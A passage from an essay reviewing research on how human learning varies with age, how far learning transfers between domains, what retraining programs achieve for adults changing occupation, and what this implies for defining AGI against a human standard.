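Another solution is to choose people who start at the same level. *A Golden Age for Motor Skill Learning?* (Solum, Lorås and Pedersen, 2020) did this with 27 people aged about 10, 18 and 40, who each threw 200 darts with their weaker hand. The 10-year-olds' average error shrank by 4.8 centimetres, the 18-year-olds' by 9.2 and the 40-year-olds' by 7.3. These differences were not statistically significant, and groups of eight to ten people are too small to show that the ages learn equally well. But the results don't support the belief, popular among sports coaches, that children between about 6 and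 12 learn movements best.

### Learning less and being able to learn less

Outside the laboratory, older adults often learn less than younger people. Their circumstances also differ, so this does not show that they are less able to learn.

The most obvious difference between native speakers and adult learners is how much time they have spent with the language. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition “Defective”?* estimates that a native English speaker has had 87,600 hours of exposure by age 30, assuming eight hours a day. The classroom learners in the study had received about 2,220 hours of instruction, roughly a fortieth as much, though they had probably encountered some English outside class. Even so, between 33 and 91 percent of them, depending on the task, scored within the native speakers' range. This is easier than matching the native average, since native speakers' scores also vary,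 but it is impressive after so little exposure.

Children who emigrate also get better conditions for learning the new language than their parents do. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney (2023), in *Age effects in second language acquisition*, point out that these children hear the language at school for many hours a day and want their classmates to accept them. When children lack these conditions, an early start helps much less. Pupils who took foreign-language classes from age 8 to 14 did no better than pupils who took them from 11 to 14, despite starting younger and having three more years of classes.

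Incentives to learn also change with age. A 25-year-old who spends two years training for a new occupation may work in it for forty years, while a 60-year-old who does the same may retire after five. An older person may therefore reasonably decline training that they could easily complete.

Prior knowledge can help or hinder learning. A French speaker learning Spanish already knows many similar words, but may keep applying French habits where they don't belong. Laboratory tasks that are equally unfamiliar to everyone allow a fairer comparison of learning, but they prevent a 60-year-old from using knowledge they would normally draw on.

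These differences explain a lot, but probably not everything. In Tomlin's study, older adults had the same instructions and practice schedule as younger ones but still did much worse with the untrained hand. A lack of spare time also doesn't easily explain why older people in Juhasz's study learned less of the hidden pattern. Older people therefore probably do have less ability to learn some tasks, at least over minutes or weeks. These findings don't justify the same conclusion about a year-long course in a field they already know.

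Opportunity may also affect ability itself. Hanushek and colleagues cite research which found that, among people in simple jobs, those who repeatedly faced new tasks at work had faster processing and better working memory up to 17 years later. The new tasks may have helped, or employers may have given them to people who were already quicker. The best test would give adults of different ages the same long course, with the same hours and the same reward for finishing. Chen and Hartshorne acknowledge that such an experiment is impossible for childhood language learning, because researchers cannot randomly assign the age at which someone starts.

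### What to say about age in a human standard

The best age depends on the ability. In the studies above, people responded fastest between about 15 and 29, numeracy peaked at 41 and literacy at 46, and vocabulary was still growing at 60. Combining the best age group's score on each test therefore produces another idealized generalist, a person who is several ages at once, even if every score comes from a real adult.

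A representative sample of adults, such as Burnell and colleagues propose, avoids this problem, but its average can hide large differences between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds. Reporting results by age group would show these differences. Age alone is not enough, though, because a 50-year-old who prepares budgets every week may be improving in numeracy while another who hasn't done a calculation in years is declining. A standard should therefore also include how much the people in its sample use the skill.

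A standard for learning should give each age group's starting level, gain and final score, because Tomlin's older adults gained as much as the younger ones but started and finished well behind them. It should also state how long people practised, because the older adults on Zvornik's pinching task improved over the next two blocks after the first, and a test that stopped after one block would have missed this.

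## How far learning carries over to other domains

A bookkeeper who prepares budgets every week gets better at it, but she may not get better at reading medical research or learning Portuguese. Psychologists have been testing how far practice at one thing helps with another for more than a century.

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. People improved less on the new shapes than on the practised ones. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two have elements in common. If this common-elements theory is right, near transfer should be frequent and far transfer rare. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of analytic geometry, which should help a student with calculus because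 the subjects overlap. There is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should help with calculus.

The theory is hard to test unless someone lists the common elements beforehand. Otherwise a researcher can always explain the result afterward, by pointing to some overlap if transfer occurred or some difference if it didn't.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci's 2002 paper *When and where do we apply what we learn?* lists nine dimensions of transfer that make it easier to state how far apart two tasks are. Three concern what people learn: whether they learn a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or choice of approach, and whether people must recognize for themselves that the skill applies. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since training, the purpose, whether people work alone or with others, and whether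 the task is written, spoken or done by hand.

Suppose someone learns to splint a broken arm in a first-aid class and does it a year later on a dark hillside. The field of knowledge is the same, but the place, time and purpose are very different, so calling this simply "near" or "far" transfer would leave out most of what makes it difficult.

### Why chess expertise stays in chess

Chess shows why a highly developed skill can be narrow. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, most of the master's advantage disappeared, so a better general memory could not explain the master's performance on the first task.

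The usual explanation is chunking. With years of practice, a chess player stores tens of thousands of chunks, which are meaningful groups of pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns. The player recognizes a whole group at once and recalls the moves and plans that have worked with it before. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) argues that this knowledge is too specific to be much use in other fields.

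Chunks can be narrow even within chess. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) cites a study in which chess masters had to remember positions from openings they did not normally play, or find the best move in them. Their performance fell by about one standard deviation, a large drop given that the game was the same. Chunking also explains why the student's trained memory for digits did not extend to letters. He was a runner who remembered groups of digits as race times, and he could not do that with letters.

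Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet attribute this to selection, meaning that people who already have high ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. To find out whether chess also raises ability, researchers have to teach it to one group, give another group a different activity, and compare the two groups.

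### What brain training improves

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments of this kind, many of them on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A typical exercise asks people to say whether each item in a sequence matches the item two or three places earlier. If the exercise improved working memory itself, people should also get better at reasoning and schoolwork, which depend on working memory.

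Sala and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants, in what they call a second-order meta-analysis. They measured each effect as

*g* = (gain of trained group − gain of control group) / standard deviation before training

with a small correction for sample size. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, a *g* of 0.2 would be 3 points.

The first of three models tested whether working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer). The second tested whether it improved reasoning, language, processing speed and other abilities (far transfer). The third added the far-transfer effects of music, chess, video games and games that involve physical exercise.

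Two problems can make training look better than it is. One is a placebo effect, in which people may do better because they expect to or because they enjoy a new activity. An active control group, which does some other demanding activity, helps separate this from the effect of the training. The other is publication bias, which means that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. One sign of this bias is that small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones. The researchers extended that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

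| Average effect (*g*) | All studies | All studies, corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programs on other abilities | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer shrank but remained after both corrections, while far transfer disappeared. One correction rule favoured this result, because the researchers generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero when the test for publication bias found no clear evidence of an effect. But the rule makes little difference to the conclusion, since restricting the analysis to active controls had already reduced far transfer to 0.03 or 0.04.

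Even the near transfer may be less than it appears, because people who practise memory exercises may learn tricks that work on similar exercises without being able to hold more in mind. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation because a real increase in capacity should have improved reasoning too. Near transfer also varied with age, and in the strictest analysis it was 0.49 for typically developing children, 0.14 for adults and 0.16 for older adults.

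Differences between the programs' far-transfer effects were no larger than expected by chance. For some programs this is weak evidence, since only three chess studies and four studies of video games for older adults had active controls. The experiments were also small, with a median of about 20 people per group, when reliably detecting an effect of 0.30 takes about 175 per group. Combining many small studies helps, but most of these programs lasted weeks or months, so the combined results cannot show what years of training would do.

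### The dispute over music lessons

Music is the most disputed case. Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis covered 54 studies of 6,984 children aged 3 to 16. Music training had an average effect of 0.18 on cognitive and academic tests. In studies with active controls, the average effect was 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Near and far transfer* and objected that some of the comparisons were unfair, because the music group needed far transfer to do well on the tests while the control group needed only near transfer. In 18 of these comparisons, the control group had practised working with speech sounds and was then tested on them. In two more, the control group had reading lessons and a reading test, and in another it had art lessons and a test of visual form.

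Suppose a music class and a reading class both gain 5 points on a reading test. Comparing the two classes puts the effect of music at zero, even though the music class improved as much as the children who were taught to read. A third class with no extra lessons would show how much of that gain children make anyway.

Without these 21 comparisons, the average effect was 0.21. It rose to 0.23 when Bigand and Tillmann also removed results that lacked a test before training and seven unusually influential results. They found no significant difference between studies with active and passive controls. This is weaker evidence than showing that the effect survives active controls, and the 0.23 combines both kinds of study. In the 21 comparisons, music training did 0.13 worse than the more relevant training. The margin of error ran from 0.35 worse to 0.10 better, which is too wide to conclude that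 music is as good as reading lessons for learning to read.

Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive training*, restate that far transfer is zero for music and for the other programs, but do not address the reanalysis. They also argue that researchers mistake chance variation for real differences between programs. In an example they borrow, a computer generated 30 studies with a true correlation of 0.33. The results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and only 19 were statistically significant, so a reader could easily have invented reasons why some "worked". This is a good warning against picking out one successful program, but it doesn't answer the objection about unfair comparisons, because those would distort the average however many studies there were.

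Other evidence makes a large effect unlikely. Sala and Gobet cite a study in which musically trained twins had no higher IQs than their untrained co-twins. In *Music Training and Nonmusical Abilities*, Schellenberg and Lima (2023) report that amateurs with music training score higher on cognitive tests than untrained people, but professional musicians do not. If lessons raised general ability, we would expect professionals to gain the most. Schellenberg and Lima consider the evidence that music training causes nonmusical benefits "weak or nonexistent".

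A later meta-analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues looked only at children learning an instrument and found an effect of 0.26. According to *Cognitive enrichment through art*, literacy and short-term memory improved, but general intelligence and mathematics did not. *Musical Instrument Practice as Sensorimotor and Motor–Cognitive Skill Training in Healthy Aging* describes a trial in which older adults who took piano lessons did no better on cognitive or everyday tasks than those who listened to music.

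Bigand and Tillmann were right to question the 21 comparisons, and a small benefit for children remains possible. But even their estimate of it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, far less than someone would gain if they carried learning freely between fields.

### Knowing something without using it

Brain-training studies test whether practice strengthens an ability in general. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied transfer another way in experiments published in 1980 and 1983, by giving people a specific idea and seeing whether they used it on a new problem.

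In one experiment, students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general who could not send his whole army down one road to a fortress, so he divided it into small groups that took different roads and arrived together.

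About 10 percent of students found the solution without the story, about 30 percent after reading it, and about 75 percent when also told that it might help. Many students understood the idea well enough to use it but did not notice that it applied. In the 1983 experiments, students who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it unprompted, presumably because the comparison drew attention to what the stories shared.

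Recognizing that a skill applies is one of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, and these results show how much it can matter. They also show that a test without hints can greatly underestimate what people can do with what they know.

Everyday skills, like puzzle skills, can fail to carry over to other settings. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all could do complicated sums at work, such as pricing several goods sold by weight and giving change. Yet they could not solve school-style abstract problems that were no harder.

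The researchers also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. These children did better on simple abstract problems, but only 1 percent could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. They relied on slow written methods and had trouble combining operations.

Under the common-elements theory, transfer depends on the steps people actually take, and two tasks in the same subject can have few steps in common. Both groups were doing arithmetic, but a child who prices 800 grams of potatoes by taking a fifth off the price of a kilogram uses different steps from a child who multiplies decimals on paper.

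The researchers did not randomly assign children to markets or schools, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But they ruled out several simpler explanations for the market children's success, including memorized prices and help from other people.

### What a year of school does to IQ scores

Studies of schooling provide the best evidence that learning can have broad effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets totaling more than 600,000 participants. On average, an extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 3.4 points.

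Children with higher IQs tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. The studies dealt with this in three ways, which gave rather different answers:

- Comparing people who had the same IQ earlier in life but went on to have different amounts of schooling gave 1.2 points a year.
- Comparing people before and after a change in the law that kept pupils in school longer gave 2.1 points.
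- Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school gave 5.2 points.

All three estimates are positive, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that learning never has broad effects. But an IQ test may include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly, so part of the gain could be near transfer. In an earlier study of the same question, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) found that their data fit better with education improving particular skills than with it raising general intelligence. Sala and colleagues cite both studies, consider the effect modest, and argue that a few weeks of training can hardly do more than years of school.

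The 3.4-point IQ gain from a year of school is 0.23 standard deviations, the same as Bigand and Tillmann's estimate in the dispute over music. The music courses in that dataset had a median length of 30 hours, whereas a school year has about a thousand. The tests differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it would be surprising if a short music course raised scores as much as a year of school.

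An average effect of 3.4 points for one more year of school does not show that every year adds the same amount, so multiplying it by twelve would not give a reliable total for twelve years. The evidence supports a general benefit from long, varied education, but that benefit is small compared with the knowledge that a year of studying law or chemistry provides in its own field.

### When transfer gets in the way

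Transfer can speed up new learning but also interfere with what someone already knows. Someone who knows French will learn Italian faster than Korean, but may start putting Italian words into French sentences. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off with an invented task.

Participants learned where six plants grew on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer position, such as 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials, the participants learned six new plants. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30 degrees for another, and shifted by 180 degrees for a third. Then everyone returned to the original plants.

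People did best on their first attempts with the new plants when the rule had not changed, and worst when it had shifted by 180 degrees. But when they returned to the original plants, people whose rule had shifted by 30 degrees were more likely to use the new rule by mistake than people whose rule had shifted by 180 degrees. The difference was about 20 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 31.

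The researchers gave the same sequence of plants to simple artificial neural networks, one for each participant. After a 30-degree shift, the networks applied the new rule to the old plants and lost the original one. After a 180-degree shift, they returned to the original rule without difficulty. Similar tasks shared the same representation, so learning the new rule overwrote the old one. Very different tasks had separate representations, which protected the old rule, but the network had to learn the new one almost from the beginning.

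People also differed from one another. The people the researchers call "lumpers" applied one rule to all the plants, learned the new task faster and could predict a plant's winter position without having seen it in winter. They also confused the rules more often. "Splitters" avoided this confusion and remembered individual plants better, but carried less of their learning over to the new task.

Researchers often say people can learn one task after another with little disruption, as *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* does. Holton's results suggest that this depends on how similar the tasks are. But the experiment was short, and even its "far" condition used the same map and the same kind of rule, so it can't show how a career in law affects someone's memory of carpentry. It does give a reason to doubt that anyone could carry learning freely between related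 fields without sometimes mixing them up.

### Learning a second field from the start

Weak far transfer is compatible with learning more than one field well. If knowing chess doesn't help someone learn Mandarin, they start Mandarin as a beginner, as they would have without chess, and may still learn it.

One way to measure transfer is the share of learning time that it saves:

*s* = 1 − (hours to learn B after A) / (hours to learn B alone)

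If a person needs 2,000 hours to learn Mandarin whether or not they know chess, *s*, the fraction of learning time saved, is zero. If knowing chess reduced the time to 1,800 hours, *s* would be 0.1. The person can learn Mandarin in both cases. If someone could never learn it, the cause would be something else, such as too little time or ability, and a measure of savings would not reveal it.

Most of the brain-training experiments can't show whether people are able to learn a second skill, because they train people on one task and then test them on another without teaching it. Likewise, the market children's failure on school problems shows that selling vegetables had not taught them the school methods, but it doesn't show what they would achieve after a year of good lessons.

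Holton's experiment did teach a second task, and the results support the distinction. Of the 101 people whose rule shifted by 180 degrees, 94 learned the new rule, although they had benefited least from the old one. Of the 101 whose rule shifted by only 30 degrees, 80 learned it. Some of this group may have kept using the old rule, which was nearly right. People could learn a new task even when little transferred from the old one, at least when the task was small. The adults who learned English grammar well after starting in their late twenties are better evidence, because they learned over years.

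People can also learn several fields without much transfer between them. Sala and colleagues suggest that people who excel in more than one field have high general ability, which lets them learn each field quickly. This helps explain Chollet's claim that strong chess play reflects an ability to learn many other things. A strong player would probably learn surgery somewhat faster than the average person, because chess attracts and rewards able people. But playing chess would have contributed little, so an equally able person who had never played would learn surgery just as fast.

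When transfer is weak, learning many fields takes a long time. At 10 years per career, someone who trained in turn as a surgeon, a pianist, a lawyer and an engineer would need 40 years if nothing carried over. If earlier training shortened each later career's training by 10 percent, the total would be 37 years, and even a 50 percent saving would leave it at 25.

A human baseline based on first attempts may also miss knowledge that people have but do not think to use. Giving half the participants a hint would show how much it misses.

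## What happens when adults change occupation

Many people change occupation at least once. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) used social security records to follow West German men who began work in 1975 or later. Each year, about 19 percent of those with no vocational qualification and about 11 percent of university graduates changed occupation.

### Measuring the distance between occupations

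Gathmann and Schönberg wanted to know how similar the old and new occupations were. They used a German survey, run four times between 1979 and 1999, that asked about 30,000 employees each time which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, teaching or planning. For each of 64 occupations, they calculated the share of workers who did each task. The distance between two occupations is

distance = 1 − Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / √(Σ *a*ⱼ² · Σ *b*ⱼ²)

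where *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the shares of workers in the two occupations who do task *j*. The distance is 0 if both occupations use the tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common.

Suppose there are only two tasks, selling and repairing. In one occupation, 80 percent of workers sell and 20 percent repair. In another, 20 percent sell and 80 percent repair. The distance between the occupations is 1 − 0.32/0.68, or 0.53. If 60 percent of workers in the second occupation sold and 40 percent repaired, the distance would be only 0.06.

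The average distance between real occupations was 0.24. Paper processing and printing were closest, at 0.002, and banking and unskilled construction work were furthest apart, at 0.93.

The measure describes how much two jobs overlap, not how long someone would take to learn the difference. An obvious weakness is that the distance is the same in both directions, even though a banker could start work as a labourer within days and a labourer might need years to become a banker.

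Men moved to much more similar occupations than they would have if they had picked at random, with large occupations more likely to be picked than small ones. Their moves also became shorter with experience. Ten years of work reduced the distance of a graduate's typical move by 0.16, but that of a man with a vocational qualification by only 0.03. A man's old wage also predicted his new one better after a short move than after a long one, which a preference for familiar tasks alone wouldn't explain. This is roughly what we would expect from the common-elements theory of transfer.

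Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital* that five years in an occupation was associated with wages 12 to 20 percent higher, other things being equal. Time with a particular employer or in a particular industry mattered little by comparison.

Workers don't necessarily lose all their skills when they change occupation. Gathmann and Schönberg estimated that what graduates learn in their first ten years of work raises their wages by 36 percent. Skills useful only in one occupation accounted for 14 percent of that increase, skills that carry over to similar occupations for 40 percent, and general experience for 46 percent. The share from general experience is not good evidence of far transfer, because people also use those years to find jobs that suit them better. Most of the men in the study had worked for less than eight years, so it provides little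 evidence about changing occupation at 55.

### What displaced workers lose

People who change occupation by choice often have a better job to go to. Economists therefore also study displaced workers, who lose their jobs because a plant closes or an employer cuts staff. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of displaced workers in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with their employers. Five years after losing their jobs, these workers were still earning about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. The losses differed only slightly with age.

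*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* attributes most of displaced workers' losses to lower pay in the next job, and less to time out of work. The drop in pay depends partly on how similar the new occupation is to the old one. Gathmann and Schönberg calculated that a displaced graduate with ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3 percent of his wage by moving to a very similar one and 30.1 percent by moving to a distant one. These estimates come from a wage model and leave out any pay he would lose because his old job suited him unusually well.

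How much people earn after losing a job also depends on the state of the economy. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. A recession does not halve people's ability to learn, so much of the difference must come from the shortage of jobs.

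### Broad retraining programs

Under a 1998 law, the US government gave workers vouchers for approved courses at community colleges and private training providers. Sheena McConnell, Irma Perez-Johnson and Jillian Berk reviewed the results in a 2014 proposal for The Hamilton Project, a policy program at the Brookings Institution. Within three years, 64 percent of trainees at community colleges had completed a course, compared with about 85 percent at private providers. Only about 40 percent of all trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. Since at least 64 percent of all trainees completed a course, at least 24 percent completed one without finding work in that occupation.

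Some people who dropped out may have found the material too hard, but others had practical difficulties. Fewer than 40 percent of trainees received any help to pay for child care, transport, tools or uniforms.

The effect of training on earnings depended on who was trained. One review estimated that training raised the earnings of adults with low skills by $300 to $900 a quarter. A study of laid-off workers, who typically had more skills and experience, found that a program with the same structure did not raise their earnings. This is probably because a course lasting less than a year led to jobs no better than those they could have found without it, not because they were worse at learning.

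Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, combines training with longer unemployment benefits. An evaluation found that in the fourth year after their layoff, 37 percent of the program's trainees were working in the occupation they had trained for. It found no evidence that the program raised earnings.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using 20 years of workers' records. Government investigators decide whether a group of laid-off workers qualifies, and some approve more cases than others. Chance largely determined which investigator handled a case, so Hyman could compare similar workers who had lenient and strict ones. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. This design deals with differences in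 motivation better than comparing people who chose training with people who didn't. But approval also brought the longer benefits, so the $50,000 does not measure the effect of training alone.

From 2002, the program also offered workers aged 50 and over wage insurance, which paid part of the difference if their new job paid less than their old one. Older workers already had less reason to retrain because they had fewer years left to work, and the insurance gave them another reason to take a job without retraining.

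The return to training can change considerably within a few years. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues used newer data on 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar workers who received only help with their job search. For people from occupations with high exposure to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed occupations. Training wasn't assigned at random, so some of the gain may reflect who chose to enrol.

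### Training for a particular industry

Sectoral programs train people for an industry where local employers are hiring, then help them find a job in it. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants. Earnings rose by 14 to 38 percent in the year after training. In the three evaluations that followed people for at least five years, earnings gains were still 12 to 34 percent at the latest measurement. These are among the largest effects any US training program has produced.

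One of the four, WorkAdvance, tested programs run by four organizations. The most successful was run by Per Scholas in New York, which offered a 15-week course in information technology (IT). Its 690 applicants were 31 on average, and 63 percent had some college education. Researchers offered the program to about half of them, chosen at random, and the others were free to find training elsewhere. The table's 2018 results come from *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2020), and the rest come from *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016).

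| Of every 100 people | Offered the program | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed IT training within about two years | 58 | 12 |
| Current or most recent job was in IT after about two years | 61 | 20 |
| Worked at some point in 2018 | 83 | 85 |
| Earned at least $30,000 in 2018 | 57 | 51 |

Of the 100 people offered the program, 58 finished training and 61 then worked in IT, so at least three got IT jobs without completing a course. About 41 of the 61 jobs can be attributed to the program, since 20 in every 100 people found IT work without it.

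The number of people who earned more because of the program is harder to determine, since nobody can observe what the same person would have earned without it. Average earnings in 2018 were $38,404 in the group offered the program and $32,122 in the other group, a difference of almost 20 percent. Only about 6 more people in every 100 earned at least $30,000 in the group offered the program. If those 6 accounted for the whole difference in average earnings, each would have gained about $100,000 that year, so the benefit was almost certainly spread among more people.

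The other three organizations did less well. St. Nicks Alliance, also in New York, trained people for environmental clean-up work and related jobs. About 52 percent of the people offered training completed a course in the field, compared with 20 percent of the control group. But only 32 percent had a current or most recent job in the field, compared with 20 percent of the control group, and the program produced no significant gain in earnings in the second year. Measuring only pay would have missed that many people learned enough to finish a course.

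Two of the organizations first tried to place about half their participants in jobs without training them. When they switched to training nearly everyone first, the effect on earnings became much larger. Katz and colleagues take this as a sign that the training itself matters, though both programs were new and may also have improved with practice.

### What adults can learn and what they do learn

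The share of trainees who end up doing a new job is a lower bound on the share who could have learned it. Someone who works as a network technician after a course has shown that they could learn the job, but a trainee who works elsewhere may have been able to learn it too. They may have found no vacancy, needed to stay near a sick parent, or decided that they didn't like the work.

That bound applies only to people like those who entered the program. Before random assignment, WorkAdvance screened applicants for basic skills and, in effect, for willingness to attend interviews and information sessions. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups, because everyone in both had passed. But the 61 people in IT jobs came from a hundred unusually motivated people, and a hundred adults chosen at random might do much worse.

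Earnings are a less reliable measure of learning than employment in the new field, because they can rise even when someone has learned little. A certificate may persuade an employer to interview someone who already had the ability, and the program's staff can vouch for applicants whom employers would otherwise ignore. The quarterly wage records that most US states collect include neither job titles nor hours worked, according to the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*. These records therefore can't show whether a person who earns more is using a new skill or just working longer weeks.

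The trials also cover a narrow range of learning. Most of the courses last less than a year and prepare people for entry-level jobs, so they don't show whether a 45-year-old truck driver could become a surgeon. Records of job changes don't show this either, because experienced workers seldom attempt such a large change. Researchers would learn more if they gave adults of different ages the same long course and then tested their work directly, whether or not anyone hired them.

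The existing figures, however, are more useful than such an experiment would be for predicting what adults will learn. Child care, scarce vacancies and second thoughts about a career all affect retraining, so a forecast that left them out would overestimate how many people will change occupation.

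## Which human an AGI definition refers to

Adults who change occupations mostly move to similar work or take a short course for an entry-level job, and few learn more than two or three professions in a lifetime. A machine that matched one adult would therefore do far less than a machine that matched adults collectively. Many definitions of AGI do not make clear which they require.

### Are humans general?

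Some researchers object to the human standard altogether. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argued that AGI is a confused goal because humans are specialized too. Evolution shaped people for tasks that mattered to their survival, such as walking and handling objects. Those tasks feel easier to us than chess but are much harder to program, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox. On this view, people seem general only because they rarely notice what they can't do, such as navigating by echoes as bats do.

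The paper requires a definition of AGI to set an achievable goal, fit the word "general", and let researchers measure progress. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that matching a well-educated adult fails the second requirement, because copying one specialized creature would not make a machine general.

This objection depends on an unusually strict meaning of "general". People understand what a general store is even though it does not stock everything. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, since researchers who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That risk is a good reason to add useful tasks that humans can't do, but it doesn't make the narrower goal incoherent.

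One proposal is to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. The system would not have to master all of these at once. Its progress would be measured by how fast it learns new skills.

Speed of learning is worth measuring, but someone has to choose the tasks and the people to compare against. Suppose system A reaches 60 percent on a new task within an hour and never improves, while system B takes a day to reach 95 percent. System A is faster if the target is 60 percent, but only system B reaches a target of 90 percent. The new definition requires a system to exceed humans, but the paper leaves open which humans, and exceeding the average chess player is very different from exceeding Magnus Carlsen. The paper also leaves open which tasks count as useful.

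Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk made their objection in December 2025, before the paper appeared. Hassabis was replying to LeCun, whom he accused of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis seems to claim only that people could learn any computable task if they had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the limits on real people rule out both kinds of intelligence and leave only a tiny part of all possible problems within reach.

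They are right that the part is tiny. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The number of possible rules is therefore 2 to the power of 2²⁰, which has more than 315,000 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorizing about a million separate answers.

Humans could be capable of learning only a tiny fraction of all possible rules and still be able to learn most of the rules that anyone has a use for. The rules that a doctor or an electrician uses have patterns, which is why people can teach them.

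### What "no free lunch" rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that no method of learning or searching is better than any other on average over all possible problems.

Suppose, for example, that each of three days is either wet or dry, which allows eight possible sequences. A forecaster sees the first two days and predicts the third. Whatever the first two days were, one possible sequence ends dry and one ends wet. A forecaster who always predicts that the third day will match the second will be right for four of the eight sequences, and so will one who always predicts that it will differ.

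However, predicting more of the same works well in a place where wet and dry weather comes in long spells. The theorem gives all eight sequences equal weight, but they are not equally likely in real weather.

The theorem therefore rules out a system that is better than every other across all conceivable problems, but not one that is better at everything people do, because those tasks are a small and highly patterned selection. Goldfeder and colleagues reject two other definitions as unachievable, though neither gives equal weight to every possible task. Legg and Hutter's gives more weight to simpler environments, and one from researchers at Google DeepMind requires human-level performance on "a wide range of tasks", which is far fewer than all possible tasks.

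*The Relativity of AGI* makes the choice of tasks explicit. It measures a system's generality by its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated mix, within a stated budget of time, data and computing power. For a list of separate tasks, this is

generality = Σ *p*(*t*) · *A*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the share of task *t* in the mix and *A*(*t*) is the system's performance on it. If the mix contains all possible problems in equal shares, every system scores the same. If it contains office work, scores can differ widely, and a system may be general relative to office work without being general relative to farm work.

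Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a system that divides fixed resources among more tasks has less for each, so they expect a specialist to win. This is convincing if a system has to learn each task separately, but less so if the tasks share knowledge. Suppose 100 tasks each take 10 units of resources to learn alone, or 1,000 units in total. If 8 of those 10 units go toward knowledge that all the tasks share, a system can learn that part once, and learning all 100 tasks takes 8 + 100 × 2, or 208 units.

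The weak evidence for far transfer suggests that adults save much less than this when they learn distant fields, so it makes sense for people to specialize. Language models may be different. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting the next word of a text requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that a model that masters this one task can attempt an open-ended range of others. Language is more separate in people, who may still play chess after brain damage leaves them unable to speak or understand words.

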